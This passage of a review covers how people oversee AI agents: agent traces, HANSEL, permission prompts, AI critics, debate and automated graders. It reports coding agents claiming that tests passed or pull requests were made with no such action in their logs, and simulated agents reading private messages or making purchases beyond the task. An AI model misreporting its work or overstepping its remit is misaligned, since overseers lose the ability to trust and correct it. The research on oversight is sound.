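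Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues used it in three studies of how well people find an agent's errors (*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, 2026). Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once and could intervene at any time. Excluding runs that hit technical problems or ran out of time, one of nine attempts to order a pizza went wrong, as did five of ten attempts to list a website's tuna appetisers. The third task was to calculate how much a family with two adults and children aged five and two would save over four visits to the Seattle Aquarium by buying annual passes instead of day tickets. Ten of the twelve completed attempts gave a wrong answer.

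In six of the attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth ticket price and estimated it. Three of the six participants noticed, but none of them arrived at the right answer. To see the effect of such a guess, suppose an adult ticket costs $40, a youth ticket costs $30, the two-year-old gets in free, and the family's passes cost $300.

| What the agent uses | Cost of four visits | Saving with passes |
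|---|---|---|
| The listed prices | $440 | $140 |
| A guess of $20 for the youth ticket | $400 | $100 |
| Weekend prices, $5 higher per ticket | $500 | $200 |
| Prices for local residents, $5 lower per ticket | $380 | $80 |

Every row uses the same method: find the pass and ticket prices, add up the tickets for four visits, and subtract. A user who checks only the method and the arithmetic would approve all four answers.

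The trace contained the information participants needed, but they found it long and repetitive. Only two noticed that the agent had assumed the family lived outside Washington State, which affects the price. Magentic-UI had asked one of them about it, and the other happened to be watching at the right moment.

Traces can also be wrong. According to the log of the failed pizza order, the agent had added three items to the cart. The participant believed this, although the cart in the browser held only two.

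### Standards that change during the task

The table also shows why it can be hard to say which answer is right. The real aquarium charged different prices on different days, and the three participants who noticed wanted different calculations, such as taking an average, taking the highest price or using only weekend prices. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues marked the agent's default choices as correct unless a participant had asked for something else, so stricter marking could have counted more than ten failures out of twelve.

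Participants also changed their minds as they went. Some added dishes to an order after seeing the menu, and others wanted a different format once they saw the result. One noticed that the agent had found only five of the six tuna recipes and decided that five was "probably good enough", though someone who wanted a complete list would have to reject the same output.

Benchmarks avoid this problem by fixing one answer. In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' examples, that was usually the answer that took the least work to reach, and the agent followed the same pattern. It consistently assumed that the family lived in Washington when it looked up prices for the Seattle Children's Museum, which lists them all on one page, but assumed that they didn't when it looked up prices for the aquarium, where residents have to tick a box. Better agents will make fewer mistakes, but they still can't know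 a preference that the user hasn't stated or formed yet, so Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues expect people to keep reviewing results.

### When a sensible method hides a wrong answer

The second study compared three shorter displays of a finished run. A flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order. A short text justified the answer with citations that linked to screenshots. The third listed requirements that a correct answer had to meet and assumptions, which were choices the agent had made without asking. If the task was to find a train fare for a Friday, one requirement would be that the agent had searched for Friday trains. The researchers prepared all the displays by hand.

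| | Flowchart | Citations | Requirements and assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers detected | 9 of 23 (39%) | 12 of 23 (52%) | 15 of 23 (65%) |
| Correct answers recognised | 11 of 12 (92%) | 10 of 12 (83%) | 12 of 12 (100%) |
| Average time per task | 6.5 minutes | 6.5 minutes | 8.7 minutes |

The counts are derived from the published percentages. They include some cases where participants said they had too little information and the researchers accepted this as correct.

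Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that people treat a reasonable-looking process as proof that the answer is right. Participants who approved wrong answers often gave the process as their reason. One wrote that "the overall process looks quite reasonable" and that they might have done the same. In the aquarium task, a flowchart could show the same four sensible steps whether the agent had read the youth price or guessed it, while a list of assumptions would include the guess.

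The evidence for this explanation is only suggestive, because each display came with its own tasks and the flowchart's may have been harder. The flowchart and the list also differed by only six judgments. Participants cited a sensible process when they approved right answers too, so relying on the process isn't always a mistake. An unreasonable process is a good reason to doubt an answer, but some kinds of error can still occur when the process is reasonable.

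Hiding the process doesn't solve the problem either. Participants went back to the original trace eight times with the list of requirements and assumptions, four times with the flowchart and twice with the citations. Some participants using the list felt lost without the order of events. Eight participants ranked the displays by how well they would help with checking, and on average they put the full trace first, although participants as a whole liked it least.

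### Faster reviews and misplaced confidence

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the list with the full trace. Each requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if that was unknown, or a red cross if the evidence contradicted it. Clicking on a requirement or assumption took the user to the matching step and screenshot, with the important part highlighted. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this interface and four with the ordinary trace. Half of the answers were wrong.

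Overall accuracy was 77% with the new interface and 73% with the trace. The paper's averages for each kind of judgment also reveal how many errors people caught:

| | Ordinary trace | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught (calculated) | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Correct answers accepted (calculated) | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average time when people caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
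| Confidence when people caught an error (1–7) | 3.5 | 4.2 |
| Confidence when people missed an error (1–7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The false acceptance rate was therefore 46% with both interfaces. The small gain in accuracy came entirely from two correct answers that people had rejected with the ordinary trace.

People became more confident with the new interface, especially when their judgments were wrong. This may be partly because of the green ticks. The researchers ticked every requirement that the agent reported meeting in its trace, even if the report was wrong. An automated version might check the requirements independently, which could remove some of these false ticks but would introduce other errors.

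Participants tended to check what was easy, such as the arithmetic or whether a screenshot matched the text, and missed errors elsewhere. They also had no good way to tell what the agent had overlooked. One said they could check individual facts but not whether the search was complete.

Participants could use the browser freely, and many redid the task themselves, which might also explain the similar accuracy. Redoing the task would expose errors with either interface, but few people would do it every time they used an agent.

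### Restoring the pages behind an answer

Redoing a search takes time partly because a link to a website usually opens a default page, without the agent's filters and sorting. *HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026) presents a tool that reopens the pages as the agent left them.

To measure how much of a trace matters, two researchers first went through 96 runs by web agents and marked the steps needed to understand how the agent reached its answer. An average run had about 12 steps, of which three (25%) were evidence. The rest were mostly failed attempts, abandoned searches and ordinary navigation.

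HANSEL works in three stages:

1. Software converts the agent's log into a standard list of steps, each with what the agent saw, its reasoning, its action and the web address. It groups consecutive steps at the same address into one page.
2. A language model receives the user's request, the agent's answer and the list. It picks out the pages that contributed to the answer and the passages or settings on them that matter, and leaves out abandoned plans and pages that failed to load.
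3. The tool opens those pages live and repeats the agent's typing, clicks, filters and scrolling. It then highlights the evidence in red.

In the Detroit example, the agent had searched in Highland Park, a different city. A user of HANSEL can see the wrong location on the restored page and change it there, keeping the student filter and the sorting. An empty display can also be informative. HANSEL had no evidence to show when an agent answered a question about bars from its own knowledge.

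About 80% of the pages the system selected were ones the researchers had marked as evidence, and it missed 14% of the pages they had marked. It selects only from pages the agent visited, so it can't show a cheaper flat on a site the agent didn't visit.

Fourteen people tested HANSEL on eight tasks. They used it for four, and for the other four they had the agent's answer and links to its sources. The full trace was available in both cases. Four of the agent's eight answers were wrong, and participants had to replace these with the right ones.

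| | Links and trace | HANSEL |
|---|---|---|
| Average time for tasks people got right | 168 seconds | 130 seconds |
| Overall accuracy | 75.0% | 82.1% |
| Right answer submitted when the agent was wrong | 17 of 28 | 19 of 28 |
| Right answer submitted when the agent was right | 25 of 28 | 27 of 28 |
| Confidence (1–7) | 4.82 | 6.05 |

The differences in time and confidence are statistically significant, but the difference in accuracy is not. Screen recordings suggest that the links took longer because participants kept switching between the agent's answer and a browser, and some repeated the agent's steps one by one. Of the tasks they got right with HANSEL, participants finished half without leaving the tool. They might have done so more often in ordinary use, because several found the restored pages too small to read over video.

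### What studies of 12 or 14 people can show

In both studies, a better display made reviews faster and people more confident, without a clear gain in accuracy. The time saved was larger and more certain with HANSEL. When people caught an error with Grunde-McLaughlin's interface, they did so 15% faster, but the confidence interval for that effect is consistent with no difference.

The accuracy results are much less informative. If every judgment were independent, the 95% interval for the change in errors caught with Grunde-McLaughlin's interface would run from about 28 percentage points worse to 28 points better. For errors corrected with HANSEL, it would run from 18 points worse to 32 points better. So neither study can rule out a useful improvement or a harmful decline. For an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 54% to 64%, researchers would need about 375 judgments of wrong answers with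 each interface. At two such judgments per person, as in the third Microsoft study, that means nearly 190 people.

The confidence results also mean different things. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues separated errors people missed from errors they caught, and found that confidence rose most for the missed errors, although this result is based on 11 judgments per interface. Zhang and colleagues report only overall confidence, so some of the rise may have been justified. But they also saw participants check that the agent had taken the expected actions, then accept the answer without checking whether those actions were correct.

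Half of the answers in both studies were wrong, so participants had more reason to look for errors than users of current agents do.

### Reports that coding agents write about themselves

Much larger datasets exist for coding agents, because software can record every action. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) analysed 5,851 real sessions, most of them with Claude Code, and compared the agent's plan, the log of its actions and its final report to the developer.

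In a typical session, the agent took 59 actions and made four claims about them. On average, the report referred to 9% of the actions. This may not be a fault, since most steps in the HANSEL runs weren't evidence either. A bigger problem is that a report can include claims without evidence. In one session, the agent reported that all tests had passed, but the log showed only text searches of the test files. In another, it reported creating a pull request, but the log contained no such action.

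When the researchers compared 99 claims with the logs by hand, they found support for only 36. The sample consisted of claims that simple matching rules had failed to place, so this result doesn't estimate how often agents make false reports. A claim could also be true because of an action taken before the session, which wouldn't appear in the log.

Agents dropped about 28% of the steps they had planned, and the further they departed from the plan, the more their reports resembled the plan rather than the log. Part of this link may come from the method, because a log with few kinds of action will match both the plan and the report poorly, which raises both measures. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich adjusted for the lengths of the plan, log and report, but this doesn't remove the overlap between the measures.

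If the pattern is real, developers have less reason to treat the plan as a reliable guide to what the agent did, a shortcut that Dhanorkar and colleagues observed. A report that resembles the plan will seem to confirm it even if the agent did something else. The developers also tended to trust agents more in areas they didn't know. One had released a feature in Go, a programming language the developer hadn't known a month earlier, after reviewing every line and finding that the lines "looked legit".

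Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich propose that interfaces flag claims such as "all tests pass" when the log contains no action that could have established them. Software could easily do this for a test run, but other kinds of checking are harder to recognise. In *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026), two people independently read 40 traces and agreed only weakly on whether the agent had genuinely verified anything (a kappa of 0.29). The two researchers who marked evidence steps for HANSEL agreed much more closely (0.80). People may find it easier to identify which steps led to an answer than to judge whether the agent checked it.

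None of this measures how many faulty changes developers approve. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich cite an analysis of 20,574 coding sessions by Ningzhi Tang and colleagues. In those sessions, most misunderstandings between developers and agents led to extra work and lost trust rather than damage, and most visible fixes came only after the developer explicitly corrected the agent. But misunderstandings that nobody noticed leave no correction in the record, and the number of AI-written changes awaiting review has grown much faster than the number of reviewers.

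### Approving a plan

People can review a plan before the agent acts, and reading a plan takes less time than reading a trace. In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared four ways of supervising an agent on live websites, with 48 participants. Agents took problematic actions less often under the strategies built around a plan. But these strategies did not improve people's ability to step in and correct such actions as much once they appeared on the screen. Chen and colleagues conclude that whether people intervened depended partly on whether they recognised that a risky moment needed their judgment.

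In the aquarium example, a user could have edited the plan to tell the agent to use resident prices, but could not have seen from the plan that the agent would fail to find the youth price. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) argues more generally that a user who approves a high-level plan can't catch an error in the details of a later action. Taking part in planning may not help users trust the agent appropriately either. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Gaole He and two colleagues, which found that it did not.

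### Approving each action

Asking the user about every action would, in principle, catch the errors that a plan can't show. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people who didn't work in software. They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Eleven were part of the task, and seven went beyond it, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass.

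The first group approved or refused every action. In the second group, an AI model let some actions through and passed the rest to the user, including all seven that went too far. The third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

| | Asked every time | AI model decides when to ask | Rules set in advance |
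|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of requests | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Out-of-scope actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Total time spent | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

People who saw every action still let through 40% of those that went beyond the task. Some of these actions were probably welcome. For example, 88% of people let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight. Excluding that action, the group let through 32%. The simulation involved no real money or messages, which may have made people more permissive.

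Tiredness is unlikely to explain the results, because the session was short and the group with only ten requests did no better. Rules didn't help much because participants set 81% of them to "ask", which postponed the decision. They then approved 67% of the out-of-scope actions they were asked about, compared with 40% in the group that saw every action. Yan recruited some extra people only for the rules group, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

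Over longer periods, fatigue does seem to matter. Until August 2026, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asked all users for approval by default before it ran commands or changed files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how people gradually stopped paying attention to what they approved. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approved 97% of requests. Most requests are probably harmless, so a careful user would also approve nearly all of them.

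In Anthropic's test with dangerous commands, testers stopped only 143 of 1,053 (13.6%), according to the website Hyrax. They stopped about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Users of Claude Code reject 39% of the plans they see, which Hyrax takes as a sign that they read plans more carefully than individual requests. Another possible reason is that plans more often differ from what the user wanted.

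The wording of requests may explain part of the gap between Yan's participants and Anthropic's testers. Yan's requests described each action in plain language, including the recipient or the amount of money. Coding agents often show the command itself. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but allows any code in the file to run. The paper examined 290 reports about agents' handling of files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, users let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the request contained too little information for them to decide.

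In August 2026, Anthropic stopped asking users to review every action an agent takes by default on most of its subscription plans. An automatic classifier now reviews the actions instead. In a test with dangerous commands, the classifier blocked 89% of them.

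## AI critics, debates and automated graders as help for a human judge

A second AI model can search an output for errors and leave the person to confirm what it reports. This helps when an error is easier to confirm than to find. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) uses alphabetical lists as one of its test tasks. To find a mistake in a long list, a person has to read all of it. If a critic model reports that "evolve" wrongly comes before "estimate", the person only has to check those two words.

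The method relies on the second model's help being easier to judge than the original output, which isn't always the case. Someone who doesn't know Lojban can't judge an objection to a Lojban translation any better than the translation itself. A bug may depend on so many distant lines of a program that nobody can point it out in a sentence. False objections can also take longer to dismiss than true ones take to confirm, because the person has to establish that the code works. When a critic reports no errors, the person has no objection to check.

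### A critic that lists faults

Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI asked annotators to list every fault in short summaries of long passages. Half worked alone. The others also saw up to eight criticisms written by a model, ranked by the model's predictions of their helpfulness, and could adopt, edit or ignore each one. Some of the summaries came from the same model, some from people doing their best, and some from people who had deliberately planted a subtle flaw. The people who planted the flaws later judged which of the listed faults were valid.

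| Misleading summaries | Without the critic | With the critic |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws found | 27% | 45% |
| Valid faults listed per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Share of listed faults that were valid | 73% | 71% |

The critic helped people find more valid faults without noticeably lowering the share of listed faults that were valid. But the number of invalid faults also rose, from about 0.23 to 0.39 per summary if these shares apply to everything people listed. Even with the critic's help, people missed more than half of the planted flaws. The experiment doesn't give a false rejection rate, because people listed faults and rated the summaries but never had to accept or reject a summary.

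A model may also detect a flaw without being able to describe it, which leaves the human judge to search for the error. Saunders and colleagues trained one model both to classify answers as flawed or not and to describe the flaws. Their measurements suggest it recognised some bad answers it couldn't usefully criticise, and they found no clear sign that this gap shrinks in larger models.

### CriticGPT

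McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, applied the idea to code written by ChatGPT. To train their critic, CriticGPT, they paid annotators to insert subtle bugs into the code and describe each one as if they had caught it in a review. The annotators then ranked several criticisms of the altered code. Because they knew where the bug was, they could easily tell which criticisms had found it. The researchers fitted a reward model to the rankings and trained CriticGPT to score well on it.

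One program was supposed to open files only from the folder "/safedir", but it checked only whether the file's path started with those characters. A file in a similarly named folder, such as "/safedir-old", would also pass. CriticGPT identified this flaw, and a programmer who had overlooked it could confirm it in seconds.

For comparison, annotators from the pool that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT reviewed code themselves. They had a median of five years' experience with Python and took about 50 minutes per review. CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than they did. Other annotators, who didn't know who had written each review, preferred the AI's reviews to people's 63% of the time for ChatGPT's own errors and more than 80% of the time for inserted bugs. CriticGPT had an advantage on the inserted bugs, since most of its training data contained bugs of this kind.

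In another condition, people started from CriticGPT's comments and could delete, edit or add to them. Their reviews were more thorough than those of people working alone, but contained more spurious complaints. Compared with CriticGPT's own reviews, they were no more thorough but contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints, so people contributed mainly by removing false alarms. The study measured the quality of the reviews but not whether anyone then approved faulty code.

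McAleese and colleagues came closer to measuring approval by using ChatGPT training data that an annotator had rated "flawless". When CriticGPT reported a problem with an answer, a person reviewed the answer again alongside the criticism. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second annotator rated "flawless" answers without criticisms, only 6% received a similarly poor rating. The two figures cover different sets of answers, because the first includes only those CriticGPT had objected to. Some reviewers may also have accepted mistaken objections, since these answers had no known errors to check them against.

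### The cost of invented bugs

Longer reviews catch more bugs but also contain more false claims. CriticGPT's developers could adjust this balance. The system generated 28 candidate reviews and chose the one with the highest value of

reward model's score + bonus × number of passages criticised

A larger bonus favours longer reviews. McAleese and colleagues didn't know which setting would help annotators most, because testing this would have required collecting separate training data for each setting.

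A hypothetical example shows what the choice depends on. Suppose 100 programs contain 20 bugs, and a reviewer checks every bug a critic reports, at £10 per check. The reviewer confirms 90% of the real bugs reported and wrongly accepts 10% of the false ones. Each false bug accepted leads to £50 of needless changes.

| | Cautious critic | Eager critic |
|---|---|---|
| Real bugs reported | 12 | 16 |
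| Invented bugs reported | 6 | 64 |
| Cost of checking | £180 | £800 |
| Real bugs confirmed | 10.8 | 14.4 |
| Cost of needless changes | £30 | £320 |
| Net benefit if each missed bug costs £100 | £870 | £320 |
| Net benefit if each missed bug costs £600 | £6,270 | £7,520 |

The eager critic is worth its false alarms only if a missed bug costs more than about £253, assuming the reviewer stays equally careful throughout. But four out of five of its reports are false, so the reviewer may start dismissing them. If the reviewer confirms fewer than about two thirds of the real bugs the eager critic reports, they will catch fewer bugs than with the cautious critic, whatever a bug costs.

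### Errors the critic shares with the author

A critic can't point out a mistake that it would make itself. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) compared the errors of Claude Sonnet, Gemini and groups of three people on tasks such as checking facts and spotting deceptive AI behaviour. The correlation between errors was 0.60 for the two models and 0.41 for people and a model, where 0 means the errors are independent and 1 means they always coincide.

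Suppose two judges are each wrong on 10% of questions. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 1%. With a correlation of 0.60, both are wrong on 6.4%, so the second judge misses nearly two thirds of the questions the first one misses. With a correlation of 0.41, it misses just under half. A model from a different company is therefore only a partly independent check, and a person adds more than a second model of similar accuracy would.

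Saunders and colleagues argue that a model may find faults in its own work because recognising an error is often easier than avoiding it. In their experiments, larger models wrote answers that were harder to criticise, but they were also better at criticising those answers. CriticGPT found many of ChatGPT's errors even though both came from the same family of models. Neither result shows that a critic can catch an error caused by a false belief it shares with the model that wrote the answer.

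### Debate before a human judge

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018. Two copies of a model receive opposite answers to a question and argue for them before a judge. In a common version, both write their arguments at the same time, read each other's, and respond in the next round. After a fixed number of rounds, the judge picks an answer. In training, the debater that convinced the judge would earn the reward. Unlike a lone critic, each debater has an opponent with a reason to expose its false claims. Irving and his colleagues expected debate to favour the truth because they thought it was harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie.

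Early human studies gave mixed results. According to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), short debates didn't make judges more accurate on questions about stories they couldn't read in full. Debate worked better in a 2023 study where the debaters had a text that the judge couldn't see. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes that debate worked in this study with skilled human debaters but not with GPT-4. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Akbir Khan and colleagues, 2024) also hid the text from the judge and found that judges did better when the AI debaters were more persuasive. The debaters in these last two studies had evidence the judge lacked, so the results may not apply when everyone has the same documents and the judge understands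 them less well.

Most of these studies compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer and the judge can question it. The consultant often has to defend a wrong answer. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports that people judged COVID-19 claims more accurately with debate than with consultancy, and that their confidence better matched their accuracy. This held even for people with strong prior beliefs.

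Carro and colleagues ran a larger set of experiments with 507 people and no hidden text. They wrote pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten little-known developments in science and technology, such as mirror life. Participants chose a statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words. About half the participants started with a false general belief about the topic.

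| People who chose the true statement | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |

The improvement with debate is statistically significant (p = 0.028), but the debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing, so people who ignored the debate and flipped a coin would also have improved. The percentages imply about 92 people in this group, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 47% to 68% for their final accuracy. That range includes 50%, so they may have done no better than guessing. The groups' final scores are also too close to establish that debate beat consultancy. People who answered a different question on the same topic after the debate scored 58.4%, which isn't significantly better than guessing either.

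Carro and colleagues found a larger gain when they grouped people's answers and took a majority vote, with accuracy rising from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. Discussion did not improve accuracy, which went from 63.0% to 62.2% in groups that talked for three to ten minutes after reading the debate. Across the debate and discussion groups, 61.3% of judgments were correct. People reported a confidence of at least 85 out of 100 in 28% of judgments, and 75.0% of these were correct. An organisation could accept these high-confidence judgments and send the rest to an expert.

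### Debate before a model judge

Many debate studies use a weaker AI model as the judge because experiments with people are slow and expensive. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues did this in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), on tasks that included mathematics, programming and logic. Debate beat consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer, on every task when that answer was assigned at random. But when the debaters had no information that the judge lacked, debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. A randomly assigned consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time, so beating consultancy may only show that debate misleads the judge less.

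Carro and colleagues also gave their debates to models:

| Judge | Accuracy before the debate | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only GPT-5.2's improvement and the decline for Gemma, a small model, are statistically significant. The stronger models already knew most of the answers, so they had much less to gain from a debate than people did. People therefore may not be better judges of arguments, but the results show that a model can't simply replace a person in these experiments. Gemma's result fits an idea from 2019 that debate helps only judges above some minimum level of ability.

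### Whether a dishonest debater can win

Debate doesn't help a judge if a capable debater can make a false answer as convincing as a true one. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) offers some evidence that lying is harder than arguing honestly. Its debaters convinced a model judge more often when they argued for what they appeared to believe. But debaters can believe false things, and the study couldn't measure whether the judge became more accurate because the questions were subjective.

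Evidence from groups of model judges is less encouraging. Carro and colleagues had seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discuss each debate as judges. Judges in the minority gave up a correct answer 16.5% of the time, but switched from a wrong answer to the correct one only 8.6% of the time. When the panels mixed different models and personas, minority judges gave up a correct answer 11.1% of the time and switched to it 27.8% of the time. These results concern judges persuading one another, but they suggest that the correct answer has no automatic advantage when similar models argue.

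Theoretical work has proposed debate rules that guard against obfuscated arguments, which are long arguments with a flaw that neither the judge nor the opponent can find. Another proposal is a jury with varied members, so that a debater can't win by exploiting one judge's bias. The majority votes in Carro's human experiment give this some support, though they don't show that diversity was the cause.

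### Dividing cases between people and AI

*Human-AI Complementarity* proposes sending people only the cases where the AI is unsure, instead of having the AI advise on every case. Rishub Jain, Sophie Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this by having raters check the accuracy of 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers. The AI rater could search the web and judged each sentence up to 50 times. Its confidence was the share of its verdicts that agreed.

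The AI judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly, and a majority vote of several people judged 80.6% correctly. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, people scored 71.3% and the AI 60.5%. Letting people decide those sentences produced about 30 more correct answers and raised total accuracy to 89.3%. The researchers picked the 62% threshold because it worked well on these same sentences, so the gain may be slightly smaller on new ones.

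They then tested nine ways of helping raters with the difficult sentences. Some raters saw only the AI's search results and the quotations it had selected. Others also saw some combination of its reasoning, verdict and confidence.

Only the version with search results and quotations significantly improved overall accuracy. It raised raters' accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% on sentences the AI had judged correctly, and left it about the same (61.5% and 64.0%) on sentences the AI had judged wrongly. Raters who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict did even better when the AI was right, at 84% to 86%, but significantly worse than raters with no help when it was wrong. In another version, raters saw one argument that the sentence was accurate and one that it wasn't, like a single-round debate. This neither helped nor harmed their accuracy, possibly because they ignored the arguments.

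The combined system reached 91.3% when the human raters were shown quotations. Practice may have contributed to that figure, because people from earlier rounds could take part again. In a later round, unaided raters had improved from 75.1% to 82.7% across all the sentences, and quotations no longer made a significant difference to how raters did on the difficult ones. Showing people the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence now made them significantly less accurate than giving them no help. An aid that helps beginners may therefore make the same people less accurate once they have some experience.

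### Losing the errors that only people catch

Later studies found it harder to benefit from dividing the work between people and AI. For *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) collected answers from more than 420 people to questions about science, long documents, factual accuracy and deception. GPT-5-mini alone was right 68.9% of the time. Adding human answers where they seemed more reliable raised accuracy to 69.3%. People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, and the AI's confidence was little help in identifying those questions.

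Shi, Christ and colleagues found more room for improvement in a study with 416 raters and 3,957 questions. Claude Sonnet was right on 65.3% of the questions, and groups of three people were right on another 12.7%, so a system that always picked the correct source would score 78.0%. They tried 260 combinations of tasks, confidence measures and human raters. Even with the best rule for each, accuracy averaged 0.3 percentage points below that of the better source alone.

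They also found that help from an AI made people less useful as a check on it:

| Accuracy on questions the AI got wrong | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet suggests up to three answers | 36.7% | 20.6% |
| Gemini splits the task and fills in the parts it is confident about | 36.2% | 21.8% |

People's overall accuracy hardly changed, because they also did better on the questions the AI got right. On detailed plans for unsafe actions, their accuracy fell from 89.7% to 81.2% with suggested answers and to 84.9% with divided tasks. The comparisons are observational, so other differences between the groups may have contributed.

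The system suggested several answers to make people consider alternatives. It showed the answers in random order and hid the AI's confidence, so people didn't know which one the AI preferred. They still tended to find the AI's wrong first choices convincing. When the AI's first choice was wrong and another suggestion was right, people who picked a suggestion chose the right one only 11% of the time on a test of AI deception and 16% on a test about values.

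One response to this problem is to withhold the verdict, as in the DeepMind experiment. Another is to collect some judgments before people see any AI help. An organisation could compare those with assisted judgments on the same cases to find out whether the help makes people overlook errors that the AI misses but they would have caught alone.

### Setting up an automated grader

A company that uses AI to write thousands of product descriptions can't have a person check each one, even with an AI critic's help. It can instead write down its criteria and have a program or another model apply them. People then have to judge whether the grader's results match their own standards.

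Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, built a tool called EvalGen for this task:

1. GPT-4 reads the instructions given to the AI and suggests criteria, such as a maximum length. The user edits them.
2. GPT-4 writes several possible tests for each criterion. Some are short programs, and others are questions for a language model.
3. Meanwhile, the user marks a sample of outputs as good or bad.
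4. EvalGen keeps the test for each criterion that best matches the user's marks.
5. A report shows the chosen tests' coverage, which is the share of bad outputs that fail at least one test, and their false failure rate, the share of good outputs that do.

If the user's marks serve as the ground truth, the false failure rate is the grader's false rejection rate, and its false acceptance rate is 1 minus the coverage. EvalGen combines the two measures into a single score:

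alignment = 2 × coverage × (1 − false failure rate) / (coverage + 1 − false failure rate)

Shankar and colleagues tested the method on two sets of outputs that they had marked themselves, giving EvalGen 16 marked examples from each.

| | Summaries of medical calls | Product descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Bad outputs | 27 of 84 | 49 of 100 |
| Coverage | 33% | 73% |
| False failure rate | 10% | 39% |
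| Alignment | 48% | 66% |
| Approved outputs that are bad (calculated) | 26% | 30% |

For the product descriptions, the grader caught 36 bad outputs but also rejected about 20 good ones. It approved two thirds of the bad medical summaries, some of which revealed personal information. The report shows these weaknesses, but a small sample limits its accuracy. With 16 examples, a third of them bad, the coverage figure would be based on about five bad outputs.

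### Criteria drift

Nine professionals who build products with language models then used EvalGen for up to 40 minutes. The AI they were evaluating had to name up to three well-known people or things in each of 100 tweets. Most of the professionals liked the suggested criteria, but they disagreed about whether the finished tests matched their own grades, giving ratings from 1 to 6 on a seven-point scale.

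One reason was that their standards changed as they worked, which Shankar and colleagues call criteria drift. People need criteria to mark outputs, but often discover their criteria only by marking them. Two participants first required every name the AI extracted to be a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs, they wanted to require this only of most names. Others added rules when they met a new kind of mistake. One participant, deciding whether the AI could extract "Nike" from "#Nike", said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

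When a user's standard changes, their earlier marks may no longer match it. Another participant didn't believe an output was bad but marked it as bad to stay consistent with earlier marks. A grader fitted to those marks would learn a rule that its user had already abandoned. EvalGen made this worse because users couldn't add a criterion while marking without restarting the process.

Criteria drift can be an improvement, since people may realise that their first rule was too strict or missed something. But they may also lower their standards to match what the AI usually produces, and the marks alone don't show which has happened. Shankar and colleagues doubt that criteria would settle even with more time, and compare them to legal standards, which courts keep refining as new cases arrive. They recommend letting people revise their criteria and marks together. A written reason for each change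 would also help a colleague see whether it improved the criteria or only lowered the standard.

### Refining a criterion until the grader agrees

Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Human and LLM Judgments*, studied how people revise criteria with EvalAssist, a tool from IBM. The user writes a criterion and enters a few outputs with the expected verdict or ranking. A model writes an assessment of each output, and the tool then calculates which possible verdict the model gives the highest probability. It repeats this with the options in a different order and warns the user if the verdict changes. The verdict changed in 35% of the evaluations in the study.

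Fifteen IBM employees used EvalAssist on summaries, emails and answers about company policy. For each task, they tried both direct assessment, where the model judges outputs one at a time, and pairwise comparison, where it picks the better of two. They ran significantly more evaluations with direct assessment and found its explanations more helpful. Seven preferred direct assessment, four preferred pairwise comparison, and four said it depended on the task. Neither method led to significantly more agreement between people and the model.

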